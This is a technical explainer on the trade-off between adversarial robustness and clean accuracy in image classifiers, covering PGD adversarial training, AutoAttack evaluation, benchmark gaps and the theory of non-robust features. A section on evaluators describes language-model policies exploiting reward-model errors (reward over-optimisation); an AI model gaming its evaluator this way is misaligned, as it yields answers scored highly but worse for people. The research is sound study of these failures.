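# The trade-off between adversarial robustness and accuracy on ordinary inputs

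## Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and evaluators

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct outputs when someone deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. The classifiers that best resist these alterations usually make more mistakes on unaltered pictures, and this is the trade-off between robustness and accuracy. A related problem arises in training language models, where one model scores another's outputs and training pushes the second model towards whatever the first scores highly.

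The standard example of an altered input is a photograph of a panda from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave the original photograph to GoogLeNet, an image classifier, which labelled it "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They then moved every pixel value up or down by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The picture looked the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

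The pattern of ups and downs came from the classifier itself. Training adjusts a classifier's weights θ to lower a loss $L$, a number that is large when the classifier gives the correct label little probability. One can also hold the weights still and ask how the loss responds to each pixel. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ answers this, and Goodfellow and colleagues moved each pixel by a fixed amount ε in the direction that raises the loss:

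$$\delta = \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y; \theta)).$$

They explained the size of the effect as the sum of many small changes. If a unit computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, and the weights have average magnitude $m$, this alteration shifts the sum by $\varepsilon m n$. With 100,000 inputs, an average weight magnitude of 0.01 and $\varepsilon = 0.007$, the sum shifts by 7, although no input changes by more than 0.007.

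### The two accuracies

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Many papers call it standard accuracy. Robust accuracy needs one more ingredient, a statement of what the attacker may do. The permitted alterations form the perturbation set, and the size of the largest of them is the radius, ε. In most work on images the set is

$$\Delta = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon\}.$$

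With $p = \infty$, the limit applies to each pixel value separately. With $p = 2$, it applies to the length of the whole alteration, so the attacker may change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. A common benchmark uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with $p = \infty$ and a radius of 8/255, which is eight steps on the 0-to-255 scale for pixel values.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attacker has chosen the worst alteration in the perturbation set Δ. An input that fails this test has an adversarial example, which is a version altered within Δ that the model misclassifies. The attacker can always leave the input unchanged, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

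The correct answer for the altered picture is the one a human gave for the original. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) adopts this convention and corrects the common misunderstanding that the change must be invisible. But the convention needs a modest radius. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues point out that an attacker who may move each pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could label.

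Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, write the two aims as two losses. Ordinary training tries to make the expected loss small over inputs $x$ and labels $y$ from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[L(x, y; \theta)].$$

Robust training tries to make the expected loss small at the worst allowed alteration:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(x+\delta, y; \theta)\Big].$$

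The two losses differ only in the maximum inside the brackets. The second loss, which takes the worst case, is an upper bound on the first, but the weights that minimise one need not minimise the other.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is the usual way to lower the second loss. It alternates between searching for the worst alteration under the current weights and updating the weights.

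The inner search uses projected gradient descent, or PGD, which repeats the step from the panda example many times on a smaller scale. It starts from a random point within the permitted range of the picture $x$. At each round it computes the gradient at the current altered picture $x^t$, moves every pixel by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss, and then pulls back any pixel that has strayed outside the permitted range:

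$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\Delta}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y; \theta))\big).$$

The symbol Π stands for pulling the altered picture back within the allowed radius. The method is called projected gradient descent, but here it increases the loss. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 within a radius of 8. The outer step then treats the altered picture as an ordinary training example with its original label and changes the weights to lower the loss on it. The search is run again for the next batch of pictures, because the weights have changed and the old alterations may no longer be the worst. With seven inner steps and one outer step, each update takes about eight times as much computation as an ordinary one.

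The inner problem has many local maxima, and a search that stopped at a poor one would train the network against weak attacks. To check for this, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times around individual pictures. The searches ended in different places but reached tightly clustered losses, which suggests that gradient methods rarely miss a much stronger attack. The quality of the search matters a great deal. Networks trained on single-step attacks at a large radius learned to handle those particular alterations but had no resistance to PGD. Random noise is also a poor substitute for adversarial examples. In experiments on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues found that a network trained with random pixel changes misclassified 86% to 90% of adversarial examples, compared with 17.9% for one trained on adversarial examples.

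On CIFAR-10, the network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training. With adversarial training, its clean accuracy fell to 87.3%, and it classified 45.8% of test images correctly under a 20-step PGD attack. Network size also mattered. A small network trained against PGD could collapse into giving every image the same label, even though ordinary training made the same network accurate.

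### Measuring robust accuracy

The figure of 45.8% is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, which depends on the worst alteration in Δ. Nobody can check every alteration, and when one attack fails, another may still succeed. The same CIFAR-10 network scored 56.1% against a single-step attack and 50.0% against seven-step PGD.

With some defences the error is far larger. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identify two weaknesses in plain PGD. Its step size is fixed, so the search may stall, and the usual loss function goes flat when the network is extremely confident, which leaves the attack without a gradient to follow. Multiplying all of a network's raw class scores by a large constant is enough to flatten the loss in this way, and it makes the network look much more robust without changing any of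 its decisions.

Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with settings fixed in advance:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size
- a second version that aims at particular wrong classes, with a loss function that rescaling cannot flatten
- an attack called FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the decision
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients

A picture counts as correctly classified only if the network still labels it correctly under all four attacks. For one network with 81.3% clean accuracy, apparent robust accuracy was 79.7% under the first attack alone and 40.2% under all four.

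Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case, and in 13 cases the drop exceeded ten percentage points. The robust accuracy of one defence fell from a reported 31.4% to zero.

Such errors matter for the trade-off because a defence that does nothing does not reduce clean accuracy. A 2019 defence by Wang and Zhang had 92.8% clean accuracy and a reported robust accuracy of 66.9%, which would have made it better on both counts than the Mądry network in the same comparison (87.1% clean). Under AutoAttack, its robust accuracy was 26.9%, compared with 44.0% for the Mądry network. It had appeared to avoid the trade-off because the original test was weak. Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack as a minimum standard and do not claim that it finds every adversarial example. It is still widely used. *Reducing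 information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for example, relies on it and repeats older advice to also try attacks adapted to the defence in question.

### Evaluators

An evaluator is a model that assigns a score to an output, such as an answer written by a language model. The most common kind is the reward model, which learns its scores from human or AI preferences. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, built one for summaries of Reddit posts. They showed hired labellers two summaries of the same post and asked which was better. They then took a language model, added a final layer that produces a single number, and trained it to give the preferred summary the higher number. With $x$ for the post, $y_w$ for the preferred summary, $y_l$ for the rejected one and $r$ for the score, the loss is

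$$-\,\mathbb{E}\,[\log \sigma(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))], \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry loss, named after a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons. It uses the difference between two scores to predict which answer wins. Equal scores mean even odds, a difference of 1 means the higher-scoring answer wins 73% of the time, and a difference of 3 means it wins 95% of the time. The formula uses only differences, so the score has no natural zero.

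Developers use the score in two main ways. In best-of-n selection a language model writes $n$ answers to the same prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score. No weights change. The alternative is to train the language model, now called the policy, by reinforcement learning, so that it produces high-scoring answers in the first place. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, warns that a policy trained on the score alone may exploit the reward model's errors, and gives the usual remedy, which is to maximise

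$$\mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Here π is the policy and π_ref is the model it started as. The KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far apart they are. It is the average, over answers the policy generates, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model. The coefficient β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the starting model. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty discourages the policy from settling on a single kind of answer and keeps its answers close to those the reward model was trained on.

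Best-of-n selection also changes the distribution of answers, by a KL divergence of at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$. This bound is about 1.8 for 16 samples and 5.9 for 1,000.

### A policy as an attacker

Training a policy against a reward model is roughly like running PGD against a classifier. Even if no one intends an attack, the policy searches for inputs that the reward model scores highly, whether or not they deserve the score. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies with weaker and weaker KL penalties and had people judge the summaries. Quality rose at first and then fell, until the reward model's predictions ran opposite to human preference.

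Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this decline using a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and smaller ones as the evaluators under pressure. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that true quality under best-of-n selection follows

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta' d),$$

where α and β′ are constants fitted to each evaluator (β′ is unrelated to the penalty β). Quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta'$ and is back where it began at twice that distance. The stretch beyond the peak, where the evaluator's score goes on rising while true quality falls, is over-optimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) starts from the same pattern and asks how far a policy should move, given the number of comparisons behind the reward model.

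The KL divergence is only loosely analogous to an image attacker's radius. An image attacker must stay close to a given picture, whereas a policy writes the whole answer and the KL penalty restricts only its average behaviour. If the starting model gives a particular bad answer to a prompt one time in a thousand, a policy that gives it every time has a KL divergence of log 1,000, or about 6.9, for that prompt, which is within the range that Gao and colleagues explored. They note that a tiny, well-aimed change to a policy can greatly alter its behaviour with only a small KL divergence. In their experiments the penalty worked much like stopping training early and did not improve the quality reached at a given KL divergence, though they suspected that this result depended on their settings.

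Text also lacks the convention that makes image attacks easy to score, which is that a small change leaves the correct label the same. A small edit can ruin a summary. When Stiennon and colleagues swapped the roles of the people in reference summaries, their larger reward model correctly scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. An evaluator that ignored all small changes would have failed this test.

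Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, therefore count an attack as successful if the reward model gives the higher score to whichever of two answers has the lower true reward. People, or another model standing in for them, must judge each new pair. They trained a policy to find such pairs. In a synthetic test where an answer counted only if it scored above average and was exceptionally bad, the policy succeeded on all the test prompts, while an older attack that swaps words for synonyms succeeded on none. A reward model can evidently pass a test built on small perturbations and still be easy to fool.

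### Where the cost falls

Making an image classifier robust to adversarial attacks lowers its clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports an average loss of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points across four benchmarks, compared with ordinary models of the same or similar design. Tsipras and colleagues attribute such losses to features that help classify ordinary images but can be reversed by an attacker. It is harder to determine how much of the loss is avoidable and which images it affects.

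An evaluator's ordinary inputs are answers that no one has optimised to cause scoring errors. A single accuracy figure describes its performance on them poorly, so it helps to separate measures such as discriminative ability and specificity. Discriminative ability is the probability that the evaluator scores the better of two unequal answers higher, and specificity is the probability that it gives two equally good answers the same score. Making an evaluator more robust might reduce either, and the reduction might vary with the quality of the answers. An evaluator that has learned to give unusual answers lower scores may mark down excellent answers along with fraudulent ones, since excellent answers are unusual too. Excellent answers make up the high-reward tail, the small share of outputs whose true quality is highest. Errors there would barely change an average over typical pairs, but best-of-n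 selection and policy training both depend on how the evaluator ranks the best answers.

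## How much accuracy robust image classifiers lose

Papers on robust classifiers usually report a model's clean and robust accuracy but not the clean accuracy an ordinarily trained model would have reached. A reader who sees a clean accuracy of 84% cannot tell whether robust training lowered it by two percentage points or ten. Bunzel built VanillaBench to provide that baseline.

The study covers 186 robust models, published between 2018 and 2024, from RobustBench, a public ranking of defences tested with AutoAttack. Bunzel subtracted the clean accuracy of an ordinary model from that of each robust model, using several choices of ordinary model. These included the best model on a public leaderboard, the best model available by the year the robust model appeared, and a model with the same architecture as the robust model (the same arrangement and size of layers).

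The models classify three collections of photographs. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The average results were as follows, with accuracies in per cent and gaps in percentage points:

| Benchmark and radius | Models | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap to matched architecture | Gap to best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
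| CIFAR-10, $p=\infty$, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5 | 53.4 | −7.6 | −12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, $p=2$, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8 | 76.4 | −3.5 | −7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, $p=\infty$, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6 | 32.1 | −17.5 | −29.5 |
| ImageNet, $p=\infty$, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1 | 46.7 | −8.5 | −17.9 |

No robust model beat its matched baseline by more than 0.4 points. But the rows allow attacks of different sizes. A CIFAR picture has 3,072 pixel values, and changing each by 8/255 gives a total change of length 1.74, about three and a half times what the $p=2$ benchmark allows. The attack radius for ImageNet is half that for CIFAR, so the gap of 8.5 points does not mean that robustness lowers accuracy about as much on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10.

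### The choice of baseline

The matched gap comes closest to measuring how much accuracy a given network loses through robust training. The gap to the best ordinary model measures how much accuracy a user gives up by choosing a robust classifier instead of the most accurate one available. On CIFAR-100 the two gaps differ by twelve points, because the best ordinary model reaches 96.1%, while the networks that robustness researchers favour typically reach about 81% with ordinary training.

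Matching models by year barely changes the gap on CIFAR-10 (−11.9 points instead of −12.0), because the leading ordinary models appeared early and stayed on top. Comparing with the median ordinary model cuts the ImageNet gap from 17.9 points to 9.5. But that leaderboard includes models trained on only one or a few examples, with scores as low as 38.1%, so its median is fairly easy to match.

The top model in the RobustBench ranking for CIFAR-10 has 93.7% clean accuracy. This is 1.1 points lower than an ordinarily trained network of the same family that RobustBench also lists (94.8%), and 5.8 points lower than the best ordinary model (99.5%). The robust model makes about a fifth more mistakes than RobustBench's ordinary network and almost thirteen times as many as the best ordinary model.

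The 1.1-point gap understates the accuracy loss because the robust model is much larger than the ordinary network and learned from 300 million synthetic images. Bunzel's matched averages have a similar imbalance. Many of the leading robust CIFAR models trained on between one million and 300 million synthetic images, which RobustBench does not count as extra data. The matched baselines come from standard model collections and from the papers that introduced each architecture. For ImageNet, Bunzel chose baselines trained with an original recipe over versions trained with an improved one. These choices probably hide part of the accuracy loss.

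Bunzel found a published ordinary accuracy for the exact architecture of only 90 models. For 94 others, Bunzel used a related network as the baseline, comparing the large WideResNet-70-16, for example, with the smaller WideResNet-40-8. Among models with an exact match, the average gaps on the two CIFAR-10 benchmarks are 7.9 and 4.0 points, close to the full averages. On CIFAR-100, the average gap for exact matches is 14.0 points instead of 17.5, though only ten models have one.

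Four of the 98 CIFAR-10 defences in the collection of robust models have a robust accuracy below 2%. Their clean accuracy averages 91.2%, well above the overall mean, so including them slightly understates how much accuracy robust models lose.

The leaderboards behind the other baselines are incomplete. They list 93.6% as the best CIFAR-10 accuracy by 2018, although one of Bunzel's matched baselines is a 2016 network with 96.0%. The ImageNet maximum is 91.0%, the score of CoCa, an image-text foundation model, and it doesn't change under a filter meant to exclude ordinary models with extra training data. Some figure captions also contradict the tables. According to one, no CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% clean accuracy, but the mean in the tables is 87.5%. RobustBench's own list agrees with the tables.

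### The most robust models

Bunzel's most robust CIFAR-10 model has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.3% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Its developers added MeanSparse, an operation that suppresses small variations in a network's internal signals, to an adversarially trained network. RobustBench also records the best known attack on each model, and attacks adapted to MeanSparse reduce the model's robust accuracy to 73.1%. The model therefore ranks second, behind the original network, which has 93.7% clean accuracy and 73.7% robust accuracy.

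Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained that underlying network in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They also ran a small test with people and estimated that humans would classify only about 90% of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, because roughly a tenth of the pictures no longer fit their original label. Some of the missing robust accuracy at 8/255 is therefore due to a fault in the test rather than the classifier.

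As of April 2026, the newest CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench dated from 2024, and the ranking lacked at least one stronger result. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) used a vision transformer, a network that splits a picture into patches and relates them to one another. With 50 million synthetic images and very long training, it reached 95.8% clean and 75.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, it reached 82.5% clean and 44.1% robust accuracy, compared with 75.2% and 42.7% for the RobustBench leader.

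Wu and colleagues did not report results for an ordinarily trained transformer of the same design, so the accuracy lost by making theirs robust is unknown. Their model's clean accuracy is 3.7 points below that of the best ordinary model on CIFAR-10 and 13.6 points below on CIFAR-100. Hybrid classifiers, which combine a robust network with an ordinary one, also reach about 95% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy of 68% to 70%.

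On ImageNet, the most robust model in Bunzel's data has 78.8% clean and 62.1% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is 12.2 points below that of the best ordinary model. The mean clean accuracy of newly published robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024.

A comparison among robust models alone may show no trade-off. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports new tests of RobustBench models on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, including two models with the same architecture, Swin-B. The 2022 model had 75.3% clean and 38.8% robust accuracy, and the 2024 model had 79.1% and 53.1%. Differences in training can evidently improve both, so measuring how much accuracy is lost to robustness requires comparing models whose training is otherwise the same.

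### The loss at different radii

Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained ResNet-18 networks at five perturbation radii, keeping the other settings the same. A radius of zero is ordinary training. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The last row of the table gives the robust accuracy of each CIFAR-10 model against a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255.

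| Training radius | 0 | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean accuracy (%) | 95.1 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 88.5 | 84.1 |
| CIFAR-100, clean accuracy (%) | 75.4 | 69.8 | 66.1 | 61.1 | 55.6 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, clean accuracy (%) | 60.4 | 60.2 | 58.2 | 55.4 | 51.5 |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy at 8/255 (%) | 0.0 | 20.5 | 28.7 | 36.6 | 43.1 |

Clean accuracy falls with each increase in the training radius. On the CIFAR collections, the first increases reduce it most for their size. Moving from 0 to 1/255 lowers clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by two points, while moving from 4/255 to 8/255 lowers it by about 1.1 points per 1/255. The first increase also raises accuracy against attacks of radius 1/255 from 57.9% to 86.8%. A model trained at a small radius still does badly against larger attacks, so a developer who expects attacks of radius 8/255 cannot avoid most of the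 loss in clean accuracy by training at 1/255.

On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18 loses a total of 11.0 points of accuracy and a larger WideResNet loses 9.0. Both losses exceed Bunzel's matched average of 7.6, perhaps because extra data helped many of the published robust models.

Tsipras and colleagues found the same pattern with another network, whose clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 92.2% to 89.6%, 86.5% and 79.6% at radii of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. To test whether the loss arose because the network trained only on altered pictures, they left half of each training batch unaltered. Clean accuracy at 8/255 rose to 84.7%, but robust accuracy fell from 41.9% to 37.6%.

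### Why CIFAR-100 costs more

Robust classifiers lose roughly twice as many points of accuracy on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10, both in Bunzel's averages and in Hou and Liu's controlled runs, where the losses were 19.8 and 11.0 points respectively. Both datasets have 50,000 training images at the same resolution, but CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes, so its classes are finer and each has 500 training images instead of 5,000. Comparing the two datasets cannot separate the effect of finer classes from the effect of fewer images per class.

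Adversarial training could reduce clean accuracy more when classes are finer, because similar classes lie closer together and a smaller alteration is enough to turn one into another. *Measuring Dataset Granularity* (2019) tested part of this idea on bird photographs, using 50 classes each time. After a short attack, a network's accuracy was 6.9% on a set of well-separated classes, 3.7% on a random set and 1.1% on a set of closely similar ones. This supports the claim that finer classes are easier to attack, but the experiment did not measure how much adversarial training would reduce clean accuracy on each set.

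*Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) hypothesizes that CIFAR-100 is difficult because it has fewer images per class. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) provides some support. It used subsets of CIFAR-10, which kept the classes the same, and found that the gap in clean error between robust and ordinary training shrank as the subsets grew. If that holds more widely, robust training should lose more accuracy on datasets with few images per class.

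Neither explanation fully fits Tiny-ImageNet. It has 500 training pictures per class, like CIFAR-100, and twice as many classes, yet its ResNet-18 lost only 8.9 points of accuracy at 8/255. Its pictures are larger, and its classes may be easier to tell apart than one would expect from their number. The ordinary network also misclassified 39.6% of the test pictures, so it had less accuracy to lose.

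Training at 8/255 multiplied the ResNet-18's clean errors by 3.2 on CIFAR-10, 1.8 on CIFAR-100 and 1.2 on Tiny-ImageNet. Errors therefore grew by the largest proportion on CIFAR-10, although accuracy fell most on CIFAR-100 in percentage points.

A third possible cause is atypical pictures, such as an animal in an odd pose. *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that including them in adversarial training can make a model worse on typical pictures. On CIFAR-100, which has a large share of atypical pictures, this lowered clean accuracy by up to about seven points. Fine classes and small classes might both produce more atypical pictures, so this explanation overlaps with the other two.

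### When training pictures are few

Adversarial training sometimes raises clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues trained ordinary and robust models on progressively larger samples of three datasets, using attacks with a $p=2$ limit. With few training images, the robust models could be more accurate on unaltered test images. The benefit was clearest on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and weaker on CIFAR-10 and a simplified version of ImageNet. As the samples grew, the benefit shrank, and the robust models eventually became less accurate than the ordinary ones.

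Tsipras and colleagues explain the benefit by saying that adversarial training acts as data augmentation, which adds altered copies of training examples so that a model learns which changes to ignore. A network trained on only a few images of digits may rely on accidental details, and training on altered images discourages this. Adversarial training helps only if a good classifier would ignore those alterations anyway. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that this is less true of photographs than of digits, which would explain the weaker effect on CIFAR-10.

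*Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* reports a similar exception in experiments on subsets of CIFAR-10. With one five-hundredth of the data, about ten pictures per class, the robust model could be slightly better on clean pictures, though otherwise the gap narrowed with more data. The loss of clean accuracy may therefore rise and then fall as the training set grows. On the full CIFAR-10 training set, adversarial training reached 100% accuracy on both the original and the altered training pictures, so the network had enough capacity to fit both and lost clean accuracy only on new pictures.

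On MNIST, adversarial training slightly improved clean accuracy even with the full training set. Tsipras and colleagues measured a clean accuracy of 99.31% with ordinary training and 99.36% with adversarial training at a radius of 0.1 (on pixel values from 0 to 1), a difference of five images in a test set of 10,000. At a radius of 0.3, clean accuracy fell to 97.37%.

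## Features that predict well but are easily altered

Tsipras and colleagues attribute the lost clean accuracy to non-robust features, which predict the label on ordinary inputs but can be reversed by an allowed alteration. A robust feature still predicts the label after the worst allowed alteration. Length and formatting can be non-robust features for a reward model that scores text. Ordinary training teaches a model to use any feature that predicts the label, whereas adversarial training penalises the use of non-robust features, however useful they are on ordinary inputs.

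### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues constructed an artificial problem simple enough to calculate the cost of robustness exactly. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong input usually equals the label, and $d$ weak inputs each carry a trace of it:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad\quad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1).$$

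Each weak input is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1. (Here $p$ is a probability and has nothing to do with the $p$ that describes perturbation sets.)

With $d = 10{,}000$, $\eta = 0.03$ and $p = 0.95$, the sign of a single weak input matches the label only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 keeps the mean at $0.03y$ but reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 0.01. The average is therefore centred three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, and its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong input alone.

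An attacker who can change every input by up to $\varepsilon = 0.06$ can subtract $0.06y$ from each weak input. This changes the mean of each weak input from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, and the average of the weak inputs then gives the right label only 0.1% of the time. The strong input is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 cannot change its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong input has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

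A classifier could also combine the strong input with the weak ones. The combination with the highest clean accuracy reaches 99.95%, but the same attack reduces it to about 0.6%. Tsipras and colleagues prove that every classifier for this problem faces a similar limit. If its clean accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, its robust accuracy against an attacker with $\varepsilon \ge 2\eta$ is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta,$$

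where δ is now an error rate and not an alteration.

The proof uses only the attack described above, which subtracts $2\eta y$ from every weak input. This gives the weak inputs of each class the distribution that the other class had before the attack. The strong input and the weak inputs can point to the same label or to opposite labels. For any classifier, let $A$ be the rate at which it predicts the other label when they agree, and let $B$ be the rate at which it predicts the strong input's label when they conflict. Both rates are averages over the two labels.

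Without an attack, the weak inputs always come from the correct class. The strong input agrees with them with probability $p$, and the classifier then errs at rate $A$. It conflicts with them with probability $1-p$, and the classifier errs whenever it follows the strong input. The clean error is therefore

$$pA + (1-p)B \le \delta.$$

Under attack, the weak inputs always point to the wrong label. With probability $p$ the strong input is correct, and the classifier succeeds only by following it, at rate $B$. With probability $1-p$ everything points the wrong way, and the classifier succeeds only by rejecting all of it, at rate $A$. Since $p \ge 1/2$, the factor $1-p$ is no larger than $p^2/(1-p)$, so

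$$pB + (1-p)A \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\big[(1-p)B + pA\big] \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

An attacker with other options can only do better, so this also bounds robust accuracy.

With $p = 0.95$ the multiplier is 19, so the upper bound on robust accuracy falls steeply as clean accuracy rises above 95%. The bound is 95% for a classifier with 95% clean accuracy, 76% for one with 96%, and 19% for one with 99%. A classifier that uses only the strong input reaches the 95% bound.

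### What the theorem depends on

More data does not help, because the proof covers even a classifier that knows the distribution perfectly. The training objective does make a large difference. Tsipras and colleagues analysed a linear classifier with slightly stronger weak inputs ($\eta \ge 4/\sqrt{d}$). Minimising the ordinary loss gave more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. Minimising the adversarial loss gave the weak inputs no weight, because an attacked weak input points to the wrong label on average. Accuracy was then $p$ with or without an attack.

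The trade-off requires the strong input to be wrong sometimes. If $p$ were 1, a classifier could ignore the weak inputs and never make a mistake, even under attack. The trade-off also requires the attacker to be able to shift the weak inputs far enough. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ instead of 0.06, the average of the weak inputs would still be right 97.7% of the time under attack, and it would be more accurate than the strong input with or without an attack. Finally, the proof assumes that the strong input's errors are independent of the weak inputs once the label is known. The 99.9% figure depends on the weak inputs being normally distributed and independent of each other. In place of those two assumptions, the proof needs only that a small shift can make one class's weak inputs look like the other's.

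Photographs may not meet these conditions, since evidence suggests that real image classes are well separated. Tsipras and colleagues argue that even if a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, today's networks may owe some of their accuracy to non-robust features, which robust training would still take away. They also note that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because people ignore fragile patterns that networks use.

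They looked for the same behaviour in a linear classifier that separates handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave no weight to pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold. Ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier. Adding the weakly correlated pixels back raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness.

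### Separating the two kinds of feature in photographs

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for non-robust features in ordinary image collections. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]$ is positive. Under attack, the relevant quantity is

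$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta} y f(x+\delta)\Big],$$

where δ is an alteration again. A useful feature is robust if this quantity is positive and non-robust if it is negative.

Nobody can list the features in a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks to filter them. They first trained a ResNet-50, a deeper version of the ResNet-18, adversarially on CIFAR-10. For each training picture $x$, they picked another training picture at random and adjusted its pixels until it produced activations similar to those of $x$ in the last internal layer of this robust network. They gave the adjusted picture the same label as $x$. It then contained the features of $x$ that the robust network uses. Anything else in it came from an unrelated picture and could not help predict the label.

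They trained a new network on this robust dataset without attacks. As a control, they built a non-robust dataset by the same procedure, using an ordinary network as the filter. The table shows percentage accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test images. The radius is the maximum length of the whole alteration, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Training method and data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, radius 0.25 | Robust accuracy, radius 0.5 |
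|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original pictures | 95.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.8 | 82.5 | 70.9 |
| Ordinary, robust dataset | 85.4 | 48.2 | 21.9 |
| Ordinary, non-robust dataset | 87.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Changing only the data raised robust accuracy at radius 0.25 from 4.5% to 48.2%, so vulnerability is partly a property of the data. But the new network was much less robust than the one used as the filter. Its robust accuracy was higher, at 62.5%, on constructed test pictures, so some of the gap arose because real test pictures differ from constructed ones.

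Ilyas and colleagues attacked this network with up to 2,500 PGD steps, and its accuracy levelled off at about 48%. Li, Wang and colleagues later reported in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) that such networks have limited robustness under AutoAttack with a limit on how much each pixel can change. The robust dataset was meant for a different perturbation set, so this result narrows the original finding but does not overturn it.

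### Learning from pictures with the wrong labels

In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features are enough to classify new pictures. They altered each training picture slightly, by a length of at most 0.5, so that an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen target class, and then labelled it with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog to a person might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on the original, correctly labelled test set.

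With random targets, the new network reached 63.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%, and 87.9% on a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes. In a harder version, every picture took the label of the class after its own in a fixed order, so a network that relied on the visible content of the training pictures would give the wrong answer on the test set. The network still reached 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the nine-class ImageNet.

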